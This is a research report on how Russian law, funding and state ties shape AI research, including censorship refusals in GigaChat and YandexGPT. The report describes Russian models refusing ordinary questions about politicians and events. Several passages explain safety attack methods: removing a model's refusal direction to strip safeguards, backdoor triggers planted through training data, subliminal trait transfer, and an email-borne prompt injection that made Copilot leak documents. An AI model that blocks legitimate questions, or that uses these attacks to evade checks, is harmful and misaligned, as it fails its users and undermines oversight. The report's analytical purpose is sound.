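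Researchers helped write the priorities. In February 2024 HSE University, a large state university in Moscow, and Sber began a "foresight" study, a structured attempt to predict which lines of research will matter and choose among them. According to HSE, more than 50 experts from science, business and government took part, and HSE supplied the method. By May they had produced a classification of 37 topic groups and 127 research tasks. Kolesnikov said it would become the basis of a unified national research programme in AI. Participants in the government session also decided to recommend that the Russian Academy of Sciences use it when reviewing grant applications, starting in 2025.

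Sokolov, Yatskin and Maibakh (2025), in *Identification of National Research Priorities in AI*, set out the steps. (This is Alexander Sokolov of HSE, not the military analyst in Kyiv.) The organisers:

1. mined research articles and market data for trends, and interviewed scientists who had published at top conferences;
2. surveyed Russian researchers above a modest citation threshold;
3. held workshops to sort the proposals into areas, fields and tasks;
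4. asked experts to validate and rank the results.

For the first step they also used a language model to search the public speeches of well-known people in the field, including Andrew Ng, Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk. Part of Russia's national research agenda therefore comes from what the model found in those speeches, and according to the slides, the Russian and global agendas are very close. This makes it hard to argue that officials invented the list to serve the Kremlin.

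The list includes alignment and explainability. Explainability, the closest category to interpretability, scored high on both scientific value and commercial promise, while alignment scored high on scientific value but lower on commercial promise. The study excluded social, humanitarian and economic aspects of AI. A Russian group seeking state money to study how the government should restrain its own use of AI would have trouble finding a category to apply under.

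How much the programme constrains researchers depends on how they are funded. Someone who has a permanent salary and needs only a laptop can work on an unlisted topic, but a group leader who must win a new grant every two years will probably choose a listed task and describe the group's other work in the same terms. This is an inference from the rules, since no public data compare the success rates of listed and unlisted topics.

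### Computing, data and domestic models

Research groups with grants still need computing hardware. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the full-scale invasion. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was smaller. Even Sber, the country's largest bank, is short of hardware, and in May 2026 it said it was looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat model. Universities cannot expect to do better, and even when one gets a new computing system, most of its scientists can easily lose out, as the Katerina Tikhonova affair at Moscow State University showed.

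The government now wants to organise access to domestic models as well. After a meeting of his council on science and education, Putin told the government to work out how to give researchers software that runs on Russian AI and to decide who will pay for it. RIA Novosti's *Путин поручил выработать механизм доступа к ИИ для научных работников* (2026) gives 1 March 2027 as the deadline for a report. Tyulyubaeva's *Путин поручил правительству обеспечить сбор данных для обучения национальных ИИ* (2026) describes a second order, with the same deadline, to collect scientific and technical information centrally for training Russian foundation models.

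The first order offers researchers a benefit without forbidding anything. Free access to a good Russian model would help a chemist with a small budget, but it would help an interpretability team much less, because the team needs the model's weights and a subscription usually provides only its answers. The second order could matter more to a foreign funder, because data from a project it funded might be used to train a state-backed model. The published order leaves unclear whether the collection will include unpublished work.

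### Federal Law No. 243-FZ

Putin signed the law on 26 July 2026. It has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to later government decrees. It applies to "large foundation models". To qualify, a program must learn from data, perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level, handle many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026).

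A model with a billion parameters is small. It takes up about two gigabytes in the usual format and runs on an ordinary laptop. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion. The parameter threshold alone would therefore cover many of the models that academics use for experiments, but the human-level condition might exclude the weaker ones. Nobody yet knows how officials will apply that condition.

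The law then defines two privileged categories. The summary below follows Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian developer controls every stage | A Russian developer decides the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
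| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
| Control of the developer | Russian state bodies or citizens without a second citizenship hold over 50% of votes | The same |
| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | The same |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and "traditional values" | The same |

Under these rules, a model that starts from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen can qualify as national at best. Its Russian developer cannot repeat Alibaba's training, because Alibaba publishes the weights but not all of the training data. If Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests were right, this applies to four of the five Russian models it examined. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of what a national model may build on.

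Under the voting rule, a joint venture could qualify if the foreign partner stays in the minority, according to Denuo, another law firm. Thotahewage and Tarasenko instead give the threshold as 50% or more of the capital, which a venture with two equal partners could also meet. Denuo and Pepeliaev Group agree on more than 50% of votes, so that is the safer reading. Neither firm explains whether a company with several Russian owners and no majority holder qualifies, though it is very unlikely that the drafters meant to exclude it.

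A developer with either status can receive state support. It can also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if it obtained a copy legally or the work is freely accessible. Access to customers may be a larger benefit, because the government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. A developer without the status could then lose part of the market, however good its model is.

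The values test comes closer than any other part of the law to dictating what developers build. The government has yet to write the procedure, and the law doesn't list forbidden answers. The Atlantic Council argues that this vagueness will encourage developers to go further than the rules require, for instance by refusing questions or repeating official wording. That seems likely, because a developer loses little by refusing a question about the war in Ukraine and could lose its status by answering one. In April 2026 a deputy digital minister, Alexander Shoitov, called for censorship of both users' questions and models' answers. But older speech laws were evidently enough to produce refusals, since a 2025 study that the Atlantic Council cites found them to be frequent in GigaChat and YandexGPT over a year before the law existed.

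sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) gives the timetable:

- **1 September 2026:** the general provisions took effect.
- **1 March 2027:** the duties of sovereign and national developers, the copyright exemption and the rules on labelling AI content take effect.
- **1 September 2032:** the transition period ends. Until then, an organisation in a reserved sector can keep a model that it was already using on 1 March 2027, provided it processes and stores the data in Russia.

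The government has not yet set any penalties. A draft decree would make the digital ministry the main regulator.

The law does not regulate most AI research. Denuo notes that it does not cover narrow machine learning or computer vision, so much of the software in Russia's attack drones falls outside it. The law also does not ban foreign models, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect the list of reserved uses and existing personal data law to limit them indirectly. Under the data law, sending personal data to a foreign model may count as a transfer abroad, which the user must report.

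Suppose the interpretability team downloads a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and retrains part of it. If the team has registered as a company, it may count as a "developer", since Pepeliaev Group reads the definition as including those who modify an existing model. But the law's specific duties on security, operating rules and documentation apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. A team that seeks neither status has almost nothing to comply with, but it also gets none of the benefits, which may become harder to refuse as the government adds to them.

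### The fight over the draft

Russia's draft AI law is much less strict than it would have been if the state were united and nobody could resist it. In February 2026 Grigorenko's office promised a "flexible" approach that would focus on risky uses and spare business new requirements for now, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). The digital ministry then published a broader draft, which KKMP dates to 18 March, with public comments open until 15 April. The draft includes obligations for developers, owners of AI services and even users, according to Soloviova's *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (2026).

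Companies objected, and by May the government had removed limits on the data that developers could use for training, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo reports that the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of legal experts, also objected, saying that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters dropped a ban on cross-border AI services, the rules on liability and a third category of "trusted" models, and they made labelling of AI content optional. They also changed the title from the foundations of "state regulation" to "supporting the development" of AI. www1.ru reported on the weakened draft in *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

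The Russian state does not control everything in AI, at least when it comes to commercial regulation. Two parts of the government seem to have wanted different things, and companies and lawyers changed the outcome within four months. Sber and Yandex had unusually good access through their people on the presidential commission, but they may not have done most of the persuading, since the published accounts mention the business community without naming firms.

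The episode is weaker evidence about political control. The companies won a copyright exemption and relief from costs and liability, but the values test and the requirement of Russian control remained. www1.ru also reports that the drafters left liability, data centres and cross-border models to future government acts. Ministers can use those acts to bring back some of what parliament left out, with less public argument. A company that lobbies over labelling rules risks little, unlike a researcher who refuses a military project.

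### How closely an institution depends on the state

A funder needs to know which of these pressures would reach a particular group. Most would come through the four ties that make an institution state-linked (ownership, budget, appointments and licences), but a group can also be pressured if it depends on someone else's computers.

A funder can grade each tie as strong, partial or weak. A tie is strong if officials, or a company they control, can stop or redirect the work on their own. It is partial if they can make the work slower or more expensive but the group could turn elsewhere. It is weak if they have only the powers they have over any Russian company or resident. A funder should look at the strongest tie, not the average, because one strong tie is enough to let officials stop or redirect the work. The European University at St Petersburg was private and had its own endowment, but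 it had to stop teaching when it lost its licence in 2017, officially for breaching technical rules. It got a new licence only the following year.

State universities such as HSE are easy to grade, since the government owns them and appoints their rectors. The grades below for harder cases are judgements based on public facts, and those for AIRI are the least certain.

| | Ownership | Budget | Appointments | Licences | Computing |
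|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| AIRI | Partial | Strong, through Sber | Strong, through Sber | Weak | Strong, through Sber |
| Skoltech | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Yandex | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Private team renting computers | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial or strong |

**Sber** is the clearest example of state control over a company that does AI research. The finance ministry arranged the purchase of the central bank's controlling stake, 50% plus one share, in 2020, and the Atlantic Council still describes the bank as state-controlled. The state can therefore choose the people who appoint Sber's management. However, Sber funds itself from its profits and has more AI expertise than the ministries that supervise it. It helped to design the national research programme, its head advises the president's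 commission, and it develops one of the main candidates for the new legal categories of model. For many researchers, Sber is itself one of the instruments of state direction.

AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow, opened in 2021 with Sber's backing. It is a non-profit with no shareholders, so a search for state ownership would find nothing. Its sources of salaries and computers are more informative, and both seem to come largely from Sber. AIRI's scientists publish in international journals and may have a good deal of day-to-day freedom, but they would have little protection if Sber changed its mind about a project.

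**Skoltech** is formally a private university. The Skolkovo Foundation, which the government set up to build a technology district outside Moscow, helped to found it in 2011 with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which has since left. The agency that managed the 2025 grant competition is also part of the Skolkovo Foundation. This does not prove favouritism, as Skoltech says it leads Russia in papers at top conferences and would have been a strong candidate anyway. But its founding and a large grant both came through connected institutions, and it needs a state licence to teach, so a funder can infer very little from its private status.

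The state's influence over Yandex is harder to determine. In July 2024 its Dutch parent completed the sale of the Russian business to a group of Russian investors that included senior managers and a fund with ties to the oil company Lukoil. The ownership structure announced at the time gave no state body a majority. Investment funds hold some of the stakes, so it is difficult to tell who ultimately benefits from them or whether they have changed hands since. In 2019, after politicians complained about foreign control, Yandex had given a new Public Interest Foundation the right to nominate two directors and block certain deals. If those rights carried over to the new company, outsiders close to the establishment still have some say in appointments.

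The state has probably influenced Yandex more through regulation than through shareholding. Russian law made large news aggregators responsible for material from unregistered outlets, and Yandex's news service came to show mainly approved sources. In 2022, state pressure led the company to sell the service to VK, an internet group with close state ties. AI research is less politically sensitive than news, so Yandex's researchers probably have more freedom than its editors did. But a future decision on whether YandexGPT qualifies as a national model would give officials a new way to reward or punish the company.

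A **private team** that rents computers from Sber or Yandex has only the last of these ties. How much the rental matters depends on the project. The seven-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the team could study it on one good graphics card. If the provider cancelled the contract, the work would slow down but continue. Training a large model from scratch would require hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks, which few organisations in Russia could supply.

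Renting computers from Russian providers also exposes the team's work. The Atlantic Council points out that these providers operate under laws that give the state extensive access to data. An agency could therefore learn what the team was running without contacting any of its members. A foreign funder could reduce that exposure by paying for computers outside Russia, if sanctions permitted it and the team could still access them.

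## Whose idea of safety the research serves

The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both safety and security. It is the B in FSB, and Russian speakers also use it for "AI safety". According to RT's *Путин: Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей* (2026), Putin told the AI Journey audience on 26 November 2026 that "we ourselves need to set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour" of Russia's foundation models. "Security" would be an equally correct translation of the word rendered here as "safety".

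A foundation that receives a proposal on the *bezopasnost* of language models therefore has to find out what the applicants mean. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer patients' questions. If the model recommends a dangerous dose because its developers trained it badly, that is the kind of unintended harm AI safety research tries to prevent. If someone uses the model to steal patients' records, the hospital has an information security problem. And if the model truthfully tells a patient that Russia started the war in Ukraine, a Russian official may see that as a threat too, even though the answer hurts nobody.

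Russian officials worry about AI malfunctions, attacks and political influence. A draft of the Bank of Russia's recommendations on AI in finance tells companies how to apply the information security part of a principle of "*bezopasnost* [safety or security], reliability and efficiency". Vedomosti reported that Putin wanted to protect critical infrastructure from incidents involving AI, which could mean malfunctions, attacks or both. A year earlier, he had said that language models can influence the views of entire nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). On that view, a model that promotes opinions the state opposes is a security problem even if it works as designed.

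One project can serve two of these aims, but they can also conflict. Outsiders help prevent harm when they test a model and publish its failures, but a security agency may want to keep those failures secret, and a censor needs the model to withhold information it could have given the user. The ambiguity also exists outside Russia. The British government, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

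### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on requests it should turn down, each paired with a suitable refusal. People or another model then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Many developers also add a filter, a separate program that checks the request or the answer and can replace the answer with a preset message.

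Developers can use the same procedure to train a model to refuse requests on any topic, whether those are requests for nerve agent recipes or questions about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. A team that makes refusals more reliable therefore helps developers block both.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, treat censorship as a subset of refusals, namely those that suppress politically sensitive content. To separate the two, they extract the topic of a sensitive request and ask the model only whether it can answer questions about that topic. Refusing a request to incite violence at a protest could be a safety measure, but refusing to discuss protests at all looks like censorship. They calculate:

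S = 1 − (refusal rate on the topic questions ÷ refusal rate on the original requests)

A model that refuses 40% of the original requests and 10% of the topic questions has an S of 0.75, meaning its refusal rate falls by three quarters when the possibly harmful wording is removed. A low S suggests that the model refuses because of the topic itself. The test does not detect softer censorship, such as an answer that leaves out a massacre.

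Research on how refusal works inside a model also has two uses. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in the models' internal activity. They could make a model answer nearly anything by removing that direction, or refuse harmless requests by adding it. A user in Moscow could use this method to remove political censorship from a downloaded model, but would probably also remove its safeguards against weapons questions.

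### Refusals in GigaChat and YandexGPT

The Atlantic Council's statement about censorship in Russian models is based on *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ghent University in Belgium. The study tested 14 models or model versions from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel with the prompt "Tell me about", followed by the name of a political figure. It covered 2,371 people, including politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers. Each model answered in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. Another language model compared the 156,486 answers with the people's Wikipedia pages and marked each answer as a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

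Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but the two Russian models refused far more often than the rest. The table gives the main rates from Noels and colleagues.

| Share of answers refused | GigaChat | YandexGPT | Highest rate among the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Russian | 33.5% | 27.0% | 3.4% (Gemini with default filters) |
| People born in Russia | 38.1% | 30.5% | 3.7% (Baidu's Wenxiaoyan) |
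| People born in Africa | 28.8% | 26.4% | 3.7% (Wenxiaoyan) |
| People born in the United States | 16.0% | 13.4% | 8.0% (Gemini with default filters) |

GigaChat refused only 7.5% of prompts in English, so the language of the question made a large difference. Sber may be most careful with the audience that Russian officials care about most. But both models also refused more than a quarter of questions about African figures, whom the Kremlin has little reason to protect. At least part of the pattern may therefore come from a crude rule against discussing politicians or wars, which would be easier to build than a list of people the government dislikes.

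The two companies seem to use different methods. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals in Russian (33.2 of the 33.5 percentage points) repeated a preset text, which suggests a filter outside the model. YandexGPT generated most of its Russian refusals itself (23.0 of 27.0 points), so they probably came from training. Some may have reflected a real lack of knowledge, since the version tested was a "Lite" model. One answer about Hunter Biden contained only a statement that many websites had information on the topic and a link to Yandex's search engine.

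When the Russian models did answer, they were not especially likely to leave out accusations against Russians. Noels and colleagues also counted "soft censorship", meaning that a model left out an accusation or a point of praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English answers about 47 Russian-born people whom the models widely accused of crimes, GigaChat omitted an accusation in 8.5% of cases and YandexGPT in 2.1%, against 23.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures don't show that Russian models are more candid, because the sample was small and a model that had refused to discuss the worst cases could not omit anything about them. They do suggest that in late 2024 the companies relied more on refusing to answer than on distorting answers.

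The study covers people, not events, so it doesn't measure how often the models refuse questions about the war. It also cannot prove intent, and the models it tested are two years old. A newer, smaller test is consistent with its findings. In *Iva's Shortform*, on LessWrong, Iva put 21 politically sensitive questions to GigaChat 3, whose weights Sber has released, running the model without Sber's service. Asked in Russian, it refused three questions and gave three answers with a pro-Russian bias. Alibaba's Qwen, asked 21 questions about China in Chinese, refused two and gave 19 biased answers. Another AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that much of GigaChat's censorship is done by a filter that the downloaded weights don't include.

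Russian companies may move from filtering their models' answers to changing the models themselves. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a partisan but specific critique from Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes how the former president Dmitry Medvedev and other officials attacked Russian models for "liberal" bias and lack of patriotism. The values test in the 2026 AI law gives Sber and Yandex a further reason to change what their models have learned. A filter is easy to add, but users notice it. If Sber wanted GigaChat to sound natural while giving the approved view of Crimea, it would need better control over the model's behaviour, which is roughly what alignment researchers study.

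### How a safety project can change its purpose

In agenda capture, the aims of the host institution or the state gradually replace the funder's research aims. It can happen even if no one steals money or lies in a report. The interpretability team in Moscow, with its $200,000 from a foreign foundation, could go through it in four stages.

State direction would probably start with the choice of topic. The foundation wants to know which components of a model produce deceptive answers. The institute's director wants work that also fits the national research programme, which rated explainability as more commercially promising than alignment. The team proposes to study how Russian models decide when to refuse a request, and the foundation agrees because refusals are a normal subject in AI safety.

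The **data** then determine what counts as "unsafe". To study refusals, the team needs examples of requests a model should refuse, and the institute already has a set prepared by a state-backed developer. It includes bomb-making, fraud and suicide, along with "discrediting" the Russian army, an offence under Russian law. The three researchers could remove the political examples, but they would have to explain why to their employers, possibly in writing.

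A shortage of computing power narrows the project further. The processors the foundation bought are enough only for small models, so the team must request time on the institute's machines for anything bigger. The institute can more easily approve a request to improve GigaChat's refusals than one to find out whether GigaChat misleads its users, and it may leave the second request waiting until the grant is nearly over.

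When the grant comes up for renewal, the project may look like a success. Suppose the test set has 700 requests that could lead to real harm and 300 political ones. At the start the model refuses 60% of the harmful requests and 10% of the political ones, 450 in total. Two years later it still refuses 60% of the harmful requests but refuses 90% of the political ones, 690 in total. The team can truthfully report that refusals of "unsafe" requests rose from 45% to 69%, although the model is no better at preventing harm. The foundation may renew the grant on that basis. If it declines, the team will apply for state money with results that suit the state.

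A funder that asks for results by category would catch this misleading calculation, but would find it harder to notice that the team never ran a study on deception.

No public source documents this happening to a foreign-funded AI safety project in Russia, though few such projects are known. The argument rests on incentives, which are mixed, since researchers helped choose the national programme's topics and institutes want papers at foreign conferences. Safety researchers at American companies also face pressure to do work that protects the product, though they can resign and publish their reasons.

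### The registry of trusted models

Russia came close to having its security agencies decide whether a model was safe enough for government use. The digital ministry's draft law of March 2026 proposed a registry of "trusted" models. Only registered models would have been allowed to run in government information systems, or in significant critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations.

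The Russian law firm BGP Litigation, in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), sets out the conditions a model would have had to meet:

- security requirements from the FSB and from FSTEC, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which protects state information systems against foreign intelligence;
- processing of data only inside Russia;
- quality requirements that ministries, state corporations or the central bank would write for their own sectors.

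This was mostly information security, but the same draft also contained duties familiar to AI safety researchers. Companies operating AI systems would have had to record incidents and immediately suspend any system that threatened life or health. They would also have had to test for uses that broke Russian law, as Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes, and Russian law covers political speech as well as fraud. The draft generally exempted defence and state security, so it would not have regulated autonomous weapons.

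The agencies probably could not have done the checks. T-invariant's *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 32* (2026) uses an experiment by Anthropic researchers to explain why. They gave one model a preference for owls and trained a second model on its output, which never mentioned owls. The second model came to prefer owls too. An inspector could have read every line of the training data and found nothing suspicious. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, so it matters most to developers who start from Qwen's weights and train on text from another version of Qwen, and much less to those who train a model from scratch.

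Someone who controls the training data can also plant a hidden trigger, teaching a model to behave normally until a rare phrase appears in its input and then to do something else, such as writing code with a security hole. An inspector who doesn't know the phrase has to guess it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 125 trillion possible three-word phrases, and a laboratory that tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all.

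Even a harmless model can be part of a dangerous system. T-invariant mentions a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an ordinary email that, when Copilot read it, would make the assistant send the attacker confidential documents without the user clicking on anything. Certifying the model would not have helped, because the weakness lay in what the assistant could read and send.

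Some methods for catching inherited preferences exist, although T-invariant writes that there are none. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, four teams looked for an objective that its researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. FSTEC's access to a Chinese open model would fall between the two, because it could download the weights but not see the training data. New interpretability methods would be useful both to FSTEC and to safety teams in London or San Francisco, which also want to find hidden objectives.

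The registry never became law. T-invariant correctly reported on 30 April that it was still in the bill after the first concessions to business, and anyone who relies on accounts from that spring will wrongly conclude that it exists. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reported on 22 June that the new version dropped the trusted category. Three days later the digital ministry also removed the testing requirement for operators, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

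The law still places some security duties on developers of sovereign and national models, and FSTEC keeps its older powers over government systems. But the general duties to record incidents and suspend dangerous systems disappeared, while the check for "traditional values" stayed. The Russian Linux site LINUX.ORG.RU remarked on the oddity of this check, which will require officials to confirm that a set of numbers complies with spiritual and moral values. The law therefore does more to protect the state's idea of acceptable answers than to protect people from faulty AI.

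### Publishing an unwelcome result

Funders of safety research pay partly to learn about problems with AI models. If the team in Moscow discovered that GigaChat would explain how to make a nerve agent, or that it gave Russian users false medical advice, people outside the institute might not hear about it.

Much would depend on what the team found. The fight over the draft law, which by T-invariant's count involved more than 150 experts and company representatives, showed that some criticism is possible. A paper that reports a low score in Russian grammar or a new way to trick a filter would probably cause little trouble, and Sber might even be grateful for it, particularly if the developer had time to fix the fault first. The nerve agent finding would be more awkward, but Sber and the FSB would both want the fault fixed, and a private report might get that done faster than a paper.

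The foreign funder would then have paid for an improvement without learning about it, and other developers could not check whether their own models had the same fault. A private report also leaves the decision to the people it embarrasses. According to Meduza, a source told RBC that Sber's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's for national status. If a paper cast doubt on either status, the developer could lose access to government customers, so it would have a commercial as well as a political reason to delay publication. AIRI appears to depend on Sber and would find it very hard to refuse a request to delay.

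A study showing that GigaChat hides the truth about Bucha would have to state what the truth is, which could expose a Russian author to prosecution. A complaint that the model is too liberal would carry no such risk, since Medvedev has already made it. Published research could therefore give a badly misleading picture of Russian models even if every sentence in it is accurate, because only one kind of political criticism gets published.

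The best evidence on political refusals comes from elsewhere. Noels and colleagues, whose funders included the Flemish government, Ghent University and the European Research Council, worked in Belgium and needed only access to the models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan at Stanford and Xu at Princeton found much higher refusal rates in Chinese models than in others. A researcher in Moscow who wanted to work with Pan on extending that study to Russian models would have to consider that Russia declared Stanford an undesirable organisation in April 2026. A foundation that cares about censorship in GigaChat can pay people abroad to measure it and has little reason to ask anyone in Russia to take the risk.

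The March draft could have made even testing a model's defences legally difficult, because it forbade users to bypass built-in safety mechanisms. BGP Litigation thought the ban would probably cover prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. Safety researchers routinely use such attacks to find weaknesses. The ban seems to have been dropped along with the other duties on users.

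There is no known case of a Russian institution suppressing an AI safety paper. This is only mildly reassuring, because there would be no record of papers that researchers decided not to write.

### Results that are useful whoever pays

Some research keeps its value even if the sponsor has bad motives. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because readers can check each step without trusting the author. An interpretability result about an open model such as Qwen requires almost as little trust. If a team in Moscow identifies the components that produce false answers, a group in Toronto can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. Other groups can also test a new attack or a method of finding hidden triggers, as long as the paper describes it in enough detail.

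Open tests are also fairly portable. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) presents POLLUX, an open-source test of how well models write in Russian. The authors work for Sber, which has an obvious interest in how its own model, GigaChat, scores. But they publish detailed criteria for each kind of task, and the grading models output a justification with each score, so a sceptical user can remove a criterion that favours GigaChat and run the test again.

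*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AI safety. It evaluates how safely models respond in Kazakh and Russian, including where people use both. Most of its authors work at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state-linked institution in Abu Dhabi. A developer in California would struggle to write such a test without native speakers, and Kazakh users benefit from it regardless of who pays the authors. But whoever writes a safety test decides what counts as unsafe, so the developer should still read the questions before using it.

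Other results are less useful abroad. If a team reports that a closed model is safe, outsiders who can't test it have to trust the team and its employer. A filter trained on the institute's data reflects the institute's political judgements as well as its sensible ones, and separating them may take more work than building a new filter. Advice on standards is even less useful, since it has value only if the adviser was free to give different advice.

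A result that is easy to check can still be harmful. A better method of training refusals would be reproducible and would help a censor as much as a safety team. How much it would help the censor depends on what the censor could do without it. GigaChat's preset refusals did not require a foreign grant, and the methods for training a model on human preferences are already public, so one more paper on blocking dangerous requests would probably add very little. Research on changing a model's opinions without visible refusals would add more, because the Russian companies did not seem to be good at that when Noels and colleagues tested their models.

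Work on detecting hidden behaviour in open models therefore looks like the safest choice for a foreign funder. The FSB might use it to inspect Chinese software, but that would do little harm to anyone else, and outsiders can verify the results on their own machines. Outsiders could also use the same methods to help find out what a Russian developer had trained its model to hide. But a team capable of this work could do it in Belgrade or Berlin, where it could publish without anyone's approval.

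## What Russian law does to researchers with foreign funders

A team that stays in Moscow and takes money from a foreign foundation faces legal risk under four bodies of Russian law. The one that has received the most coverage lately, which requires FSB approval for joint research, carries the lightest penalty.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB approval | Planned research with foreign participation in a listed field | The FSB | None named in the decree |
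| Foreign-agent status | Foreign support or influence, plus political activity, publishing or collecting certain information | Justice ministry | Two years in prison for repeatedly breaking the reporting rules |
| Undesirable organisation | Taking part in, financing or organising the work of a banned body | The Prosecutor General bans the body, courts convict the person | Four years for taking part, five for financing, six for organising |
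| Treason | Passing on state secrets, or helping a foreign organisation act against Russia's security | The FSB investigates, a court tries the case in secret | Life |

None of these laws is specific to AI, and no one in Russia is publicly known to have been punished under them for AI safety research. The evidence of how they are applied comes from cases involving physicists, a science charity and people who signed a letter the authorities objected to.

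### Approval by the FSB

In June 2025 Putin signed Federal Law No. 159-FZ, which lets the FSB block some research with foreigners. The science ministry had drafted the law in February, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia's scientific collaboration abroad*. Also in February, Putin urged the FSB to be "calmer" about civilian technology and not to classify scientists' achievements.

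Under Government Decree No. 1894 of November 2025, an institution enters a planned project in a state research database if a foreign citizen, a foreign organisation or a Russian organisation with foreign founders will take part. The science ministry has five days to pass the entry to the FSB, which has 60 days to decide whether to approve the project, according to Charter 97's *Russian Scientists Banned From Working With Foreigners* (2025). Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025) puts the process at up to 70 days, about a tenth of a two-year grant. An applicant can reapply after a refusal, but the review period starts again and the FSB takes its earlier decision into account.

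Several reports greatly overstate how much research this covers. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *FSB Has Taken Control of Science in russia* (2025) states that all civilian research has needed the FSB's approval since 1 September 2025, and Russian Life writes that researchers need it for "any international contact". The timetable in the law itself, *Федеральный закон от 24.06.2025 N 159-ФЗ* (Российская Федерация, 2025), is slower:

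- On 1 September 2025 the law came into force, but without the duty to seek approval. Institutions had to start recording certain contracts with foreigners.
- On 1 March 2026 the duty to seek approval became part of the law on science.
- On 1 April 2026 it began to apply to institutes and universities that do research for the state under a "state assignment", the usual form of basic state funding.
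- On 1 September 2028 it will begin to apply to everyone else.

Published accounts disagree about whether state institutions had to comply from March or April. Charter 97 gives March, when the duty entered the law, but the law applies it to those institutions only from April. *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2025) also gives April. A state university such as HSE is therefore probably subject to the rule already, while Yandex and a private team should have until 2028.

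Even at a state university, the rule covers only fields on a government list. In December 2025, Thotahewage and Tarasenko wrote that no such list existed, and that the government planned to choose fields critical to national security and economic development. Later coverage does not seem to mention a published list, so it is unclear whether one now exists or includes AI. AI would be an obvious candidate, since the director of the FSB sits on the president's AI commission. A funder's lawyer should check the government's official legal portal before assuming that AI is or is not covered.

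A list drawn up on the planned criteria would be more likely to include machine learning than philology, which is hardly critical to national security. This casts doubt on the popular prediction that the FSB will focus on peaceful subjects such as philology. The New Times' *Today, the law on FSB control over science, education, and technologies* (2025) reached that conclusion because the database excludes defence orders, projects involving state secrets, and work for the defence ministry and several other agencies.

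An older rule may matter more to a Western foundation. T-invariant's *Research Troops*, written while the law was still a bill, describes a March 2022 government directive that bars universities and institutes from approving cooperation agreements with certain foreigners, including organizations registered in, and people with passports from, any of 49 "unfriendly" countries. These include the United States, Britain and the members of the European Union. If institutions apply the directive as T-invariant describes it, the institute in Moscow could not sign the foundation's grant agreement even if the FSB had no objection to the project.

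Paying the three researchers personally would remove the need for the institute's signature, but the approval rule might still cover them. Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain that those who must apply include, "among others", legal entities whose statutes provide for research, so it is unclear whether an individual with a stipend must apply.

### Foreign-agent status and the Dynasty Foundation

A law of July 2022 lets the justice ministry designate anyone it considers to be under foreign influence as a foreign agent, without going to court first. A foreign grant counts as foreign support, which meets one of the law's two conditions. The other is that the person does something on a list that includes political activity and publishing material for the general public. The law excludes science from political activity, but only if it respects Russia's national interests, so the exclusion gives the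 least protection to research that officials dislike.

A foreign agent must label everything they publish and report regularly on their income and spending. They also cannot teach in state institutions or receive state financial support. A researcher at a state university who was given this status would probably lose their job, even if they were never prosecuted.

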